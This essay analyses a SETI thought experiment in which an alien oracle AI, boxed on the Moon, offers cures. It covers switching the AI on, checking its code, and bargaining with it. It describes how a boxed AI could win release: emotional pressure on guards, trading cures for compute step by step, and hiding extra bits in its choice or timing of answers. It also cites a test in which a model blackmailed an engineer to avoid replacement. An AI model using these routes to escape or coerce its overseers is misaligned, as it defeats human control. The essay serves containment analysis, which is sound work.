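# An oracle AI that promises cures: whether to switch it on, and whether its human guards can refuse to release it

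## The scenario: an alien AI in a box that offers cures

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions. Since at least 2002, writers on AI safety have argued over whether people could confine a very capable oracle indefinitely while benefiting from its answers. Michael Hippke, an astronomer at Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, applied this question to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for signals from other civilisations. In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018), they imagine that a signal from space contains an oracle and ask whether the people who receive it could study it safely.

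The long message in their thought experiment opens with a header in which the senders call themselves friends. They say they have attached the galactic library, in the form of an AI that will quickly learn the recipients' language and answer their questions, and they include instructions for running the code. Only a small group within a government body has the message. They keep it secret, but they are curious, so they build a computer in a box on the Moon and run the code there. Readers of the paper can imagine any safety devices they like, and the paper suggests remote-controlled fusion bombs that can end the experiment at any time. The AI then converses with its keepers in text and may offer them, among other things, a cure for cancer.

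One reason to send a program is that it can answer questions on the spot, avoiding a long wait. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) treats an interstellar link as a wireless network with an extreme delay. Sending a question to even the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years.

The scenario favours the AI's guards. Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, argues in *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of getting them, would be widely available before anyone understood what they contained. The SETI community's own code of conduct, updated in 2026, calls for open sharing. Hippke and Learned accept that nobody could contain a message that arrives repeatedly and that amateurs can pick up. They argue that containment fails even under the best conditions. If they are right about the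 secret Moon base, a copy of the message on the internet is a worse problem still, and it may be dangerous even if they are wrong.

### The argument in six steps

1. A complex message needs a computer, because nobody can work through large diagrams, compressed files or billions of instructions by hand.
2. Processing such a message on a computer means running foreign code.
3. Running an AI brings no benefit unless somebody converses with it.
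4. Conversation allows the AI to trade, for instance a cure against a little more computing power, and to appeal to the feelings of a guard whose daughter is dying.
5. The people involved go home after work, news leaks out, and part of the public may come to want the AI free.
6. If some chance of release remains in every period, release comes sooner or later.

The first steps of the scenario are the most solid. Hippke and Learned point out that even TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is a full programming language, so a file of equations can contain a harmful program. By contrast, the SETI Decrypt Challenge, a puzzle an astronomer set in 2017, consisted of 1,902,341 bits that encoded a simple black-and-white image. Once a reader recognizes that, they can do the rest of the work on paper, and any harm would have to come from what the picture means.

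From the third step on, the argument concerns only messages that contain an AI, and it becomes an argument about people. Here the paper says that, according to current research, "even well-designed boxes are useless" against a sufficiently intelligent AI. One of the two sources it cites is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, but the abstract of that paper makes the much weaker claim that controlling an oracle "presents considerable challenges".

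Releasing the AI would also not be harmful in itself, so Hippke and Learned add that humans dominate the Earth through intelligence and that a superior AI might come to regard them as irrelevant, with human extinction as the worst result. They hedge this with "maybe not". The steps make a good case that no procedure brings the risk of running such a message to zero, but they include no estimate of how large the risk is.

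That gap shows in the paper's two recommendations. According to the abstract, complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case". In the conclusion, the authors judge the risk to be very small and the potential benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" reading an incoming message. These do not strictly contradict each other, since the abstract concerns a receiver who will accept no risk and the conclusion gives the authors' own weighing. But the conclusion's optimism fits poorly with the sixth step. If release is only a matter of time, the box does not reduce the risk in the long run, and the optimism has to rest entirely on malicious civilisations being rare or unlikely to reach us first.

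The two authors seem to disagree about whether aliens would be benevolent. In Universe Today's *If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it Without Reading it?*, Learned sees "no compelling reason at all to assume benevolence" and thinks of what has happened on Earth when societies met a technologically advanced invader. Hippke, in the same article, finds it overwhelmingly likely that a message would be positive.

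### Terms

The philosopher Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion took place. A box is the physical and informational isolation in which people run a possibly dangerous AI. In this scenario, the box consists of the distance to the Moon and the narrow text channel. A gatekeeper, or guard, is a person who talks with the boxed AI and can release it.

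Activation is the decision to run the AI inside the box. Release is the decision to let it act outside the box, which can happen in stages. Guards who build a machine from the AI's blueprints without understanding them have already let the AI act on the world, even if its computer never leaves the Moon.

Bait is a promised benefit that gives the receivers a reason to run or release the AI. Alexey Turchin lists four kinds in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. The senders may offer a gift that will solve all medical and energy problems, power over everyone else who received the message, or a connection to a galactic internet. They may also warn of a common enemy and propose an alliance. Turchin grants that any of these offers could be honest. He also expects that if tens of thousands of people had the program, one of them would run it out of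 curiosity, even without bait.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, and manipulation is the unfair kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly different test, which is whether the influence works without the target's full awareness or understanding.

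The two tests can give different answers when the AI offers a cure. Suppose it offers a guard a real cure in exchange for its freedom and hides nothing about its plans. A guard who accepts knows what is going on, so the offer is not manipulation by the test of awareness. It is harder to settle whether the offer exploits the guard's fear for a child, which would make it manipulation in the DeepMind sense. In either case, the AI gets free without lying.

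### Earlier versions of the idea

In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, scientists receive a radio message with the design of an advanced computer. Once they build it, the computer gives them instructions for making a living being, Andromeda, and uses her to try to take over humanity. In Turchin's retelling, the technology serves as bait, because the scientists' greed for it overcomes their first suspicions. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar program in his book *Mind Children* (1988). It fools its finders with promises of new opportunities, makes millions of copies of itself, and then uses the planet's resources to send more copies to other worlds.

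Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab in the United States, brought the worry to SETI researchers at a conference in 2002. His paper, *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), called for SETI signals to be decontaminated, meaning checked for harmful content. Millions of personal computers were then processing telescope data for the volunteer project SETI@home, and Carrigan feared that a signal could infect them. Critics reasonably replied that a computer virus exploits the quirks of a particular kind of machine, and that aliens many light years away cannot know the quirks of ours. The SETI League publicised one such rebuttal, in which Leech found the fears unfounded.

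Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) reports that Carrigan returned to the subject that year, arguing that a message can easily be so large that its readers cannot tell what it is for. The critics' reply does not address this point. A reader's comment under the article distinguishes a virus, which has to break into an existing machine, from a Trojan horse, which can include a description of its own computer for people to build. The description can be short, because Turchin estimates that a Turing machine, the simplest kind of general-purpose computer, needs only a few tens of transistors or logic elements. The Moon base AI is a Trojan horse in this sense. Its receivers follow the instructions willingly, so incompatible hardware does not protect them.

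Meanwhile Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, had argued that the weak point was the person at the terminal. The central line of a dialogue he published in 2002 is "Humans are not secure." He claimed that a mind far above the human level could talk its way out through a text channel, however secure the hardware was. To support this he devised the AI-box game, in which one person plays the boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper. He mentions in the rules that the players can agree beforehand on an exotic variant in which the AI was "decoded from an interstellar signal". He also defines release more narrowly than the Moon scenario requires. A gatekeeper who accepts blueprints for a nanotechnology device has not lost the game, although Yudkowsky notes that a real AI could obviously use such a device to escape.

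By March 2005, a blog post titled *Can we run an Alien AI?* had combined the two lines of thought. It accepts Yudkowsky's reasoning, applies it to a program received from space, and adds that the AI could make its promises to "the people with keys to the box" instead of to humanity. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a long academic treatment of oracle AI in 2012, and the paper with the Moon base scenario followed in 2018. Garrett considers the 2018 paper the strongest statement of the case that a complex message could carry technical hazards, but he prefers careful stewardship of such a message to leaving it unread.

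### Unknown goals, and who chose them

The Moon scenario assumes that the AI would take chances to get out, and the usual explanation does not require malice. Here, a program has a goal if it selects its outputs for the results they bring about. More computing power and more ways of acting usually help to achieve those results, while being blown up by a fusion bomb does not. Leaving the box is therefore useful for a wide range of goals, most of which have nothing to do with harming anyone. *Can we run an Alien AI?* considers an AI that spreads by broadcasting itself. It would need its hosts' resources for computers and transmitters, and it might treat the hosts very well or discard them. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky extends the worry to an AI that only "wants to answer questions", if it is powerful and does not share human values. However, an AI with modest goals that it can satisfy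 inside the box gains little from release, and the receivers cannot tell from a friendly header whether theirs is that kind.

An alien AI is an oracle only because the box limits it to answering questions, and its senders may have designed it for any purpose. Keepers who built their own oracle are in a better position. They chose its training, can test weaker versions first, and can try to make a system that aims only to give good answers. But their influence over its goals is still far from control. Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, recalls that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being replaced, which Anthropic presumably did not intend to teach it to do.

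Turchin also sees a difference in how an alien AI would reach us. Humanity uses perhaps a hundred-millionth of its resources to send messages to the stars, while a self-copying AI that had taken over a civilisation would use most of that civilisation's energy to send them. He puts the ratio at about ten million to one, so one captured civilisation among ten million healthy ones would send half of all the signals. If so, we can't judge the average message by how friendly the average civilisation is. The calculation assumes that such an AI exists somewhere, and its figures for the resources used on messages are guesses. Turchin himself thinks the necessary conditions are not very likely to occur together.

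The alien AI looks weaker in one respect than a language model built on Earth, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The alien AI starts out knowing nothing in particular about humans, and its keepers decide what to teach it. Turchin would answer that a program with many earlier successes behind it will suit the typical young civilisation quite well. The receivers also start out ignorant of the aliens. Garrett warns that decoding software trained only on human material may produce a fluent, coherent reading that is unfaithful to the signal, so the receivers could not even be sure that the header meant "friends".

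### Three separate questions

The scenario raises three questions. The first is whether the receivers should run the AI at all, which depends on the senders' likely intentions and on how secure the box is. The second is whether they can get a cure from the AI without releasing it, which depends on whether people can check and manufacture something they did not invent. The third is whether the guards can keep refusing to release the AI, year after year, whatever it tells them and whatever the public demands.

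Most of the six steps concern the guards, but the abstract's conclusion is about whether to switch the AI on, and the guards' reliability doesn't settle that question. A receiver who expects the guards to release the AI eventually might still switch it on, believing that its senders are almost certainly kind. Another who trusts the guards completely might leave it off, because a cure that nobody can check is useless while the AI stays in its box.

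## Whether to switch it on: weighing a promised cure against extinction

In a remark to Universe Today, Hippke asked whether people would accept a 1% risk of dying in exchange for a 99% chance of a cure for every disease. The numbers are only illustrative. Many seriously ill patients would accept such odds for themselves, but the keepers of the Moon computer would be accepting them for everyone on Earth.

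### A 1% risk for everyone alive

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If the cure prevented all of them, a 99% chance of getting it would save an expected 61 million lives a year, which would equal the expected deaths after about sixteen months.

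This break-even time is also how far ahead of human medicine the alien cure has to be. If human researchers would find the same cures within a year anyway, the keepers would be accepting 83 million expected deaths to prevent 61 million.

The result depends heavily on what the AI offers. In the Moon scenario it offers a cure for cancer, which kills roughly ten million people a year, and a cure for cancer alone would take more than eight years to break even. Hippke's two percentages also add up to 100, so they exclude the possibility that the message is harmless but useless. With a 1% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a cure for everything and an 89% chance of nothing, breaking even takes more than thirteen years.

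The bet looks better if we count years of life instead of deaths. Bostrom assumes the average person has about 40 years left. A 1% risk of immediate death shortens that person's expected life by 0.4 years, so the cure only has to lengthen the average life by about five months to offset the risk. A cure for cancer would very probably do that, since most people alive today will still be alive at the end of the eight years.

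All of this leaves out people who have not been born, and including them can change the answer. *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom's essay against rushing towards superintelligence, quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A full percentage point is then worth at least 100 trillion lives, and a cure that saved 62 million people a year would need at least 1.6 million years to make up for adding that much risk. If possible future people were given a thousandth of that weight, the cure would still need at least 1,600 years. The estimate assumes that humanity could have an enormous future, and many philosophers deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist. But anyone who gives such people much weight will reject Hippke's bet, unless the AI would also lower some other risk of extinction.

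A patient consents to their own operation, but a small secret group on the Moon project would be choosing for billions of people who have never heard of the message. Haggstrom thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and the same reasoning applies to running one from space. He also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. A healthy twenty-year-old also has far more to lose from the bet than someone with months to live.

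However, the demand for consent also applies to deleting the message, because a secret group that deletes it decides for everyone, including those the cure would have saved.

### What a friendly header proves

The 1% in Hippke's bet has to come from somewhere, and the message itself offers one obvious piece of evidence, because its senders call themselves friends. Bayes' rule gives the weight of such evidence:

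odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a well-meaning sender writes this ÷ chance that a hostile sender writes this)

"Hostile" here covers any sender whose program would do serious harm, intended or not. Suppose that before the receivers read the header, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a well-meaning sender. Nearly every hostile sender would include a greeting, and so would most well-meaning ones, say nine in ten. After the receivers read the greeting, the odds are about 89 to 1, a slight shift towards a hostile sender.

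The attached program may be better evidence of the sender's intentions. Hippke and Learned advise humanity never to transmit code, and instead to send a plain text encyclopedia, images or music in a format that needs no advanced computer. Considerate aliens might reason the same way and leave out code. If only one well-meaning sender in ten would attach an AI, while practically every hostile one would, the odds that the sender means well fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. I made up the one-in-ten figure for illustration, and it could be far too low, since a friendly sender has a good reason to include something that can answer questions without a delay of years.

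A promised benefit is no better as evidence. The Moon message combines two of the four kinds of bait on Turchin's list, the gift and the connection to a galactic network. A sender can promise as much as it likes, so if a receiver decides by multiplying the promised benefit by a fixed probability, the sender can always get the program run by promising more. Turchin notes that even a useful-sounding warning, such as one that a certain physics experiment would destroy the planet, might be meant only to keep us from having some technology. A real cure, included in plain text, would be better evidence that the senders know medicine, but a hostile sender with a large library could easily give one away.

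### How many senders are hostile?

If the message hardly moves the odds, most of the work falls to the odds before reading. With Turchin's ratio of ten million signals from a captured civilisation to one from a healthy one, the chance that a random signal comes from a captured civilisation depends on how common such civilisations are:

| Captured civilisations | Chance that a random signal comes from one |
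|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Hippke's 1% therefore corresponds to one captured civilisation in a billion. Nobody has any evidence for choosing one row of the table over another. Turchin adds that the first capture could have happened without anyone planning it, through a harmless research program that sent its results home and then mutated into one that mainly spreads itself. Signals that spread better would become more common, and there has been time for about fifty rounds of copying if civilisations are about 100 million light years apart.

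The ten million is the weakest part of the argument. It comes from assuming that healthy civilisations all spend as little on messages as we do, which Turchin puts at less than a million dollars. But a few generous civilisations would change the average. If one healthy civilisation in a thousand devoted a thousandth of its resources to friendly broadcasts, healthy civilisations would on average send about a hundred times more than he assumes. Cooper recounts that Carl Sagan went further and believed that any species able to put so much energy into signals for so long must be peaceful. Turchin replies to this kind of optimism that members of a group can cooperate with each other and still harm outsiders, just as the cells of a fox get along very well while the fox eats mice.

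The argument also depends on distance, because an AI that can travel between galaxies at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost together with its message and wouldn't need bait. If captured civilisations were common and sent out strong signals, astronomers should already see such signals from many sources, and Turchin acknowledges that they don't. Finally, a captured civilisation may survive, so the table gives the chance that the program spreads itself, which may be higher than the chance that it kills its hosts.

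Most people in SETI think the danger is low. Turchin says the astronomer Seth Shostak told him he knew about the risk of receiving such a message but did not consider it serious. Garrett told Cooper that the concern is legitimate. He thinks researchers might be able to study a download in quarantine, with no outside network, although some risk of a connection would probably remain. Cooper compares SETI with crossing a road, which carries a small risk without being dangerous. The comparison seems fair for listening, but it fits running an alien AI less well, because we know roughly how often pedestrians die, and someone who crosses a road carelessly does not endanger the whole species.

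Another SETI author, Penny, has argued that since nobody can determine the probability of harm, there is no reason not to listen. But that probability may still be large, and the same ignorance could support not listening.

### When even odds look good

Turchin also describes a case in which running the alien AI would be sensible even if it had a 50% chance of destroying us and a 50% chance of rescuing us. If 99% of young civilisations go extinct, so that humanity has a 1% chance of survival on its own, running the AI raises our chance of survival fiftyfold.

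The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the two numbers, a 1% chance of survival without the AI and a 50% chance with it. If humanity's own chance is 80%, running the same AI lowers it to 50%. The 50% is as uncertain as the 1%. In the table above, it corresponds to one captured civilisation in ten million. If all captured civilisations are deadly and all others helpful, the AI still offers a 9% chance when one in a million is captured, which is better than 1%, but it offers no advantage at one in 100,000.

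The two numbers may not be independent either. Turchin argues that messages of this kind spread best when young civilisations are common but usually die before they become rivals. Finding such a message would therefore suggest that our own prospects are poor. The receivers would have more reason to think they needed help just when they had most reason to distrust the message. Still, an average over all civilisations is weak evidence about ours, whose circumstances we can examine directly.

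Turchin would consider the program in a narrower situation than the numbers alone describe, where people have little confidence in building safe AI themselves and see signs of an approaching catastrophe. In this example, the receivers lose nothing by leaving the program off until such signs appear, as long as they keep a copy.

### Checking the program before it runs

It would be much better to find out whether the program is harmless before running it. The best-known argument that this is impossible starts from the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A yes-or-no question that no single procedure can answer for every case is called undecidable.

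Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. It covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker can always tell whether a program has some property, and that a program which runs forever without producing anything lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the proof works with the roles reversed.)
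2. Take any program X whose halting is in question. Write a new program that first runs X and, if X stops, goes on to do something that has the property.
3. The new program has the property if X stops, and lacks it if X runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether X stops. Since no procedure can do that for every X, no such checker exists.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this construction to harm. Their new program runs X and then a routine that harms humans, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem. They concluded that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The 2021 journal version received a lot of press attention.

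In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) imagine a space probe whose AI meets a more advanced alien one, and mention that a signal from space could turn out to be a program. They argue that a checker would have to be at least as powerful as the program it checks, and appeal to Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" can already prove X. This limits what a checker can prove about its own reliability, but it doesn't imply that a weak checker can never prove anything about a stronger program. A programmer who plays chess badly can still prove that a chess program makes only legal moves. The theorem therefore does not establish Hein and Baxter's assumption that the weaker AI cannot prove the alien program safe.

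Undecidability has also come up in the debate about sending messages to aliens. To prove that a problem is undecidable, one has to show that solving it would solve the halting problem, as Alfonseca and colleagues did. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) presents a proof that the risk of sending messages is undecidable, but it only shows the reverse, that the question can be restated as whether some program halts. Easy questions can be restated this way too. For example, one can write a program that halts exactly when 17 is prime, and it is still easy to find out whether 17 is prime.

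Even a correct proof leaves the keepers' question open, because they have one program and the theorems are about a method that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes this distinction when it introduces Rice's theorem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, similarly says that the result does not rule out practical work on safety.

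No method can decide whether a program halts for programs of every size, but researchers have now done so for every program with five internal states. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions are with the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a very small program can run before it stops. At the time, about forty of the five-state programs were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled all of them, with a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts. The longest run that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

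The keepers did not need a perfect checker, either. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers that may answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". The keepers could use a safety checker of this kind and refuse to run anything it marked "unknown". They would turn away some harmless programs, possibly including this one, but Rice's theorem does not rule out such a checker.

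The practical obstacles are much more serious. Five-state machines are tiny. The record holder in 2016 for six states ran for more than 10^36534 steps, and an AI is vastly more complicated. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program, but points out that nobody has shown that this is possible for advanced AI. Alfonseca and colleagues add that existing verification methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems we want it to solve.

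*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building AI from the start out of parts with proven properties. The keepers did not design the alien program, but its senders could have built it this way and attached the proof. Checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one, and a hostile sender could not produce a valid proof that its program was safe, so such a proof would be much better evidence than a friendly header.

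Somebody would still have to define "safe" in mathematical terms. The keepers might be able to prove that the program never uses more than a certain amount of memory or writes more than a thousand characters at a time. But whether those characters would lead a guard to do something disastrous depends on the guard as well as the program, and no one knows how to state that as a theorem.

### Storing the message and waiting

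Receivers can store the message without running it, although Hippke and Learned write that receivers can only "choose to destroy such a message, or take the risk". A stored program does nothing, and receivers can still study the parts that don't need to be run. Deleting the message gives up the benefit for good unless the signal repeats, and if it does repeat, deletion doesn't remove the danger either. The main risk of storage is that someone steals the file or that a later, less patient group takes charge of it.

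Turchin proposes that receivers keep the contents and exact origin of the message secret, follow no instructions in it and run no program from it. If the signal is dangerous, a satellite could jam it so that nobody else can download it. The draft of SETI's new code of conduct that Cooper quotes calls for safe handling and secure storage of the data, but does not expressly address the danger.

Turchin's preferred protection is to wait until humanity has built its own powerful AI, which could examine alien messages much as antivirus software examines files. He would even postpone SETI until then. Alexander Panov, another SETI author, told him that a postponement would not work and that a united international program would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin concedes that the alien AI might defeat ours, since it could be the product of millions of years of machine evolution.

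If the cure is real, delaying it by a year would lead to up to 62 million preventable deaths, or about 0.75% of the population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it loses only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is Hippke's 1%, a year of study would have to remove about three quarters of it. If the risk is 20%, removing about a thirtieth of it would be enough.

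Bostrom's paper works through the same trade-off in detail for AI that humans build. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, they face the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old for as long as they live, which gives them about 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. The threshold is so high because success adds so many years. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold drops to 33%.

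He then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances, and calculates how long to wait. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when later years of life count as much as earlier ones:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 1% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
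| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | launch now | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The longest waits come when risk is high and safety progress is moderate. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting only adds deaths, and if it moves very fast, a short wait is enough. The table's recommendations are sensitive to how people value the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year and no safety progress, the recommendation at 50% risk changes from launching now to never launching.

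Bostrom stresses that the paper considers only people who already exist, and that other factors matter for an overall judgement. His critics think this restriction determines the result. One commenter on the forum version objected that if humanity should gamble almost anything on the immortality of the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then the answer is obviously to gamble. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about current citizens than about possible people in the far future, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position without endorsing it. Haggstrom finds this reply unsatisfying because policymakers may take the numbers literally. I think the critics are right that the 97% should not guide policy by itself, but the model is still useful for seeing what people alive now would lose from a delay.

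The model does not carry over directly to a message from space, and Bostrom deliberately leaves aliens out of it. For AI that humans build, he expects safety to improve fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can probe it and change it. The keepers cannot do most of that without switching the alien AI on. Until they do, waiting can improve their understanding of the program but cannot make it safer. If they learn nothing, the top row of the table applies, and launching immediately is the best choice under the model at any of these risks.

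That recommendation assumes that the keepers can get the cure only from the oracle, but medicine on Earth keeps advancing and gives them another way. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic and has written about AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade.

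If Amodei is roughly right, the alien program would deliver cures only a few years before human-built AI found them. Human-built AI has its own dangers. In *Malware from Space* (2018), a response to Hippke and Learned's paper, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that we are more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs. But humanity is already taking that risk, and running the alien program would add another.

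## Getting a cure without releasing the AI

Suppose the keepers switch the AI on, and it offers them a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing power. Hippke and Learned write that accepting appears rational. The cure could save millions of lives a year, and a few extra processors would not let the AI leave the Moon. But they add that accepting begins a trade that "has no clear limit".

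### One trade and the next

The AI describes the cure and the keepers install the processors. A month later it offers a treatment for Alzheimer's disease on the same terms, then one for heart failure. Each trade adds 10% to the AI's current computing power, which has more than doubled after eight trades, grown more than tenfold after 25 and more than a thousandfold after 73. The AI may also start to request other things that would help it design better treatments, such as more data on human biology, a faster text channel, or laboratory equipment that it could direct itself. The keepers would have a sound medical reason to grant each request, and they might never explicitly decide to release the AI.

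The keepers may be right to make these trades. Suppose each trade adds a 0.01% risk of extinction, or 830,000 expected deaths, and each cure saves a million lives a year. If we count only people alive today, each cure saves more lives within ten months than its trade is expected to take. The same is true of a hundred such trades together, although their combined risk of extinction is about 1%.

The series goes wrong if these figures change and the keepers go on using the old ones. The AI will probably offer cures for the biggest killers first, so later cures will save fewer people. Each extra processor may also add more risk than the last, because the danger depends on the AI's total capability, and at some point it may gain new abilities. Nobody knows where that point is, and keepers who compare each request only with the situation after the previous one will not notice that they are getting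 close to it.

They could instead fix the total before the first conversation. If they send up a computer in a sealed case with a limited power supply, anyone who wants to enlarge it later would have to launch a rocket. Preparing the launch would take months, giving other people time to object.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

No court can enforce a bargain between the AI and its keepers, so it matters who delivers first. If the keepers install the processors first, the AI can keep them and supply nothing, or something that only looks like a cure. If the AI describes the cure first, the keepers can write it down and refuse to install the processors. In a single exchange, whoever delivers second gains by cheating, so the other side has little reason to go first.

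Repeated trade can solve this problem. Suppose the AI always delivers first, each cure is worth b to the keepers, each payment costs them c, and after every round there is a probability d that another round follows. Keepers who cheat save c once, but the AI never trades with them again. Keepers who pay can expect d/(1 − d) further rounds, each worth b − c to them. Paying is the better choice if

c < d × (b − c) / (1 − d), which simplifies to c < d × b.

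A cure for a major disease is worth far more than a rack of processors, so the keepers should hand one over even if another round is fairly unlikely. The AI has a similar reason to supply real cures for as long as it needs something from the keepers.

Once the AI is free, it may not need anything from its guards, and then nothing would force it to keep its promises about how it will behave. A long record of honest trades is weak evidence that it would keep them, just as the friendly header was, because a hostile AI that hoped for release would trade honestly too.

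The keepers can also refuse to trade. A refusal is credible if they will still want to stick to it when the time comes, or if they can't reverse it. "We will never give you more computing power" is not very credible from people who could easily order more processors and who know how many patients are dying. The AI can also keep repeating its offer. The refusal is more credible if the computer has no room for more parts, or if the people who could change the decision never talk with the AI. Progress in human medicine also helps, because refusing then leads to fewer deaths.

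The keepers can make a threat of their own, to destroy the AI with the fusion bombs. The threat is credible while the AI supplies nothing, because it is then useless to them and still dangerous. After the first cure, the threat is weaker, because keepers who hope for a second will hesitate to carry it out. However, they can restart the program from the stored message, and the new copy will not remember what its predecessor obtained.

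### Which questions to ask

In their 2012 paper on oracle AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend asking narrow questions whose answers people can check and understand, and whose effects people can reverse. They warn against long conversations with no set purpose. They also suggest publishing a list of proposed questions and asking only those that win a supermajority vote.

They list how to cure cancer among the questions that few people would object to asking. But a vote on the question wouldn't protect people from a dangerous answer. Hippke and Learned consider a cure that consists of blueprints for nanobots, microscopic machines that people would have to build and release into the world without understanding how they work. Voters would have approved the request for a cancer cure without knowing it would take this form.

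How well a cure meets the advice depends on what kind of thing it is:

| Form of the cure | Can people check it? | Can people reverse it? | Can people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New use for an approved drug | Yes, in trials | Mostly, by stopping treatment | Largely |
| New small molecule | Yes, but slowly | Mostly, by stopping treatment | They know its structure, but perhaps not why it works |
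| Engineered virus that attacks tumours | In part | Not if it spreads between people | In part |
| Nanobots released into the world | Only by building some | Probably not | No |

A safer question would therefore specify the form of the answer as well as the topic. The keepers could ask which of 2,000 approved drugs slows the growth of a particular tumour. If the AI answers dishonestly, some patients receive the wrong drug, but doctors already know what that drug does to people.

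The published list does not fit the Moon scenario, in which a small group keeps the message secret. The group could require a supermajority among its own members, but they all chose to run the program and probably have the same hopes for it. The advice against undirected talk is easier to follow, and it would rule out the night-time conversation in which the AI brings up a guard's daughter.

### How much a short answer can carry

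The keepers could also limit the AI to very short answers. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and an answer chosen from N possibilities carries at most log2(N) bits. An answer chosen from three options therefore carries at most log2(3), or about 1.58 bits.

A common estimate of the number of possible drug-like molecules is 10^60. Identifying one of them takes log2(10^60), or about 199 bits, which is 126 three-way answers. In principle, the keepers could number all the molecules, divide the list into thirds and ask which third contains the cure. They would then repeat this with that third, and after 126 answers one molecule would be left. At one answer a minute, this would take about two hours. The same information fits into 25 characters of ordinary computer text.

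Limiting the AI to short answers therefore still allows the keepers to get a new drug, but it also allows the AI to get out anything else of that size. The limit works better against larger designs. A one-megabyte blueprint contains eight million bits, so the AI would need about five million three-way answers to transmit it, or nearly ten years at one a minute. Keepers who count the bits can obtain a molecule and still make it impractical for the AI to send a detailed plan for a machine. They also have to control the timing of the answers, since an AI that chooses how long to wait can send information through the delays.

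The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure what people do with it. A short, true hint may let human engineers work out the rest of a dangerous machine. The AI can also choose among true answers. If a million different molecules would cure the cancer, choosing one gives the AI log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, to use for its own purposes. It could choose a molecule that is so hard to use safely that doctors need the AI's advice for every patient.

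### Testing a cure

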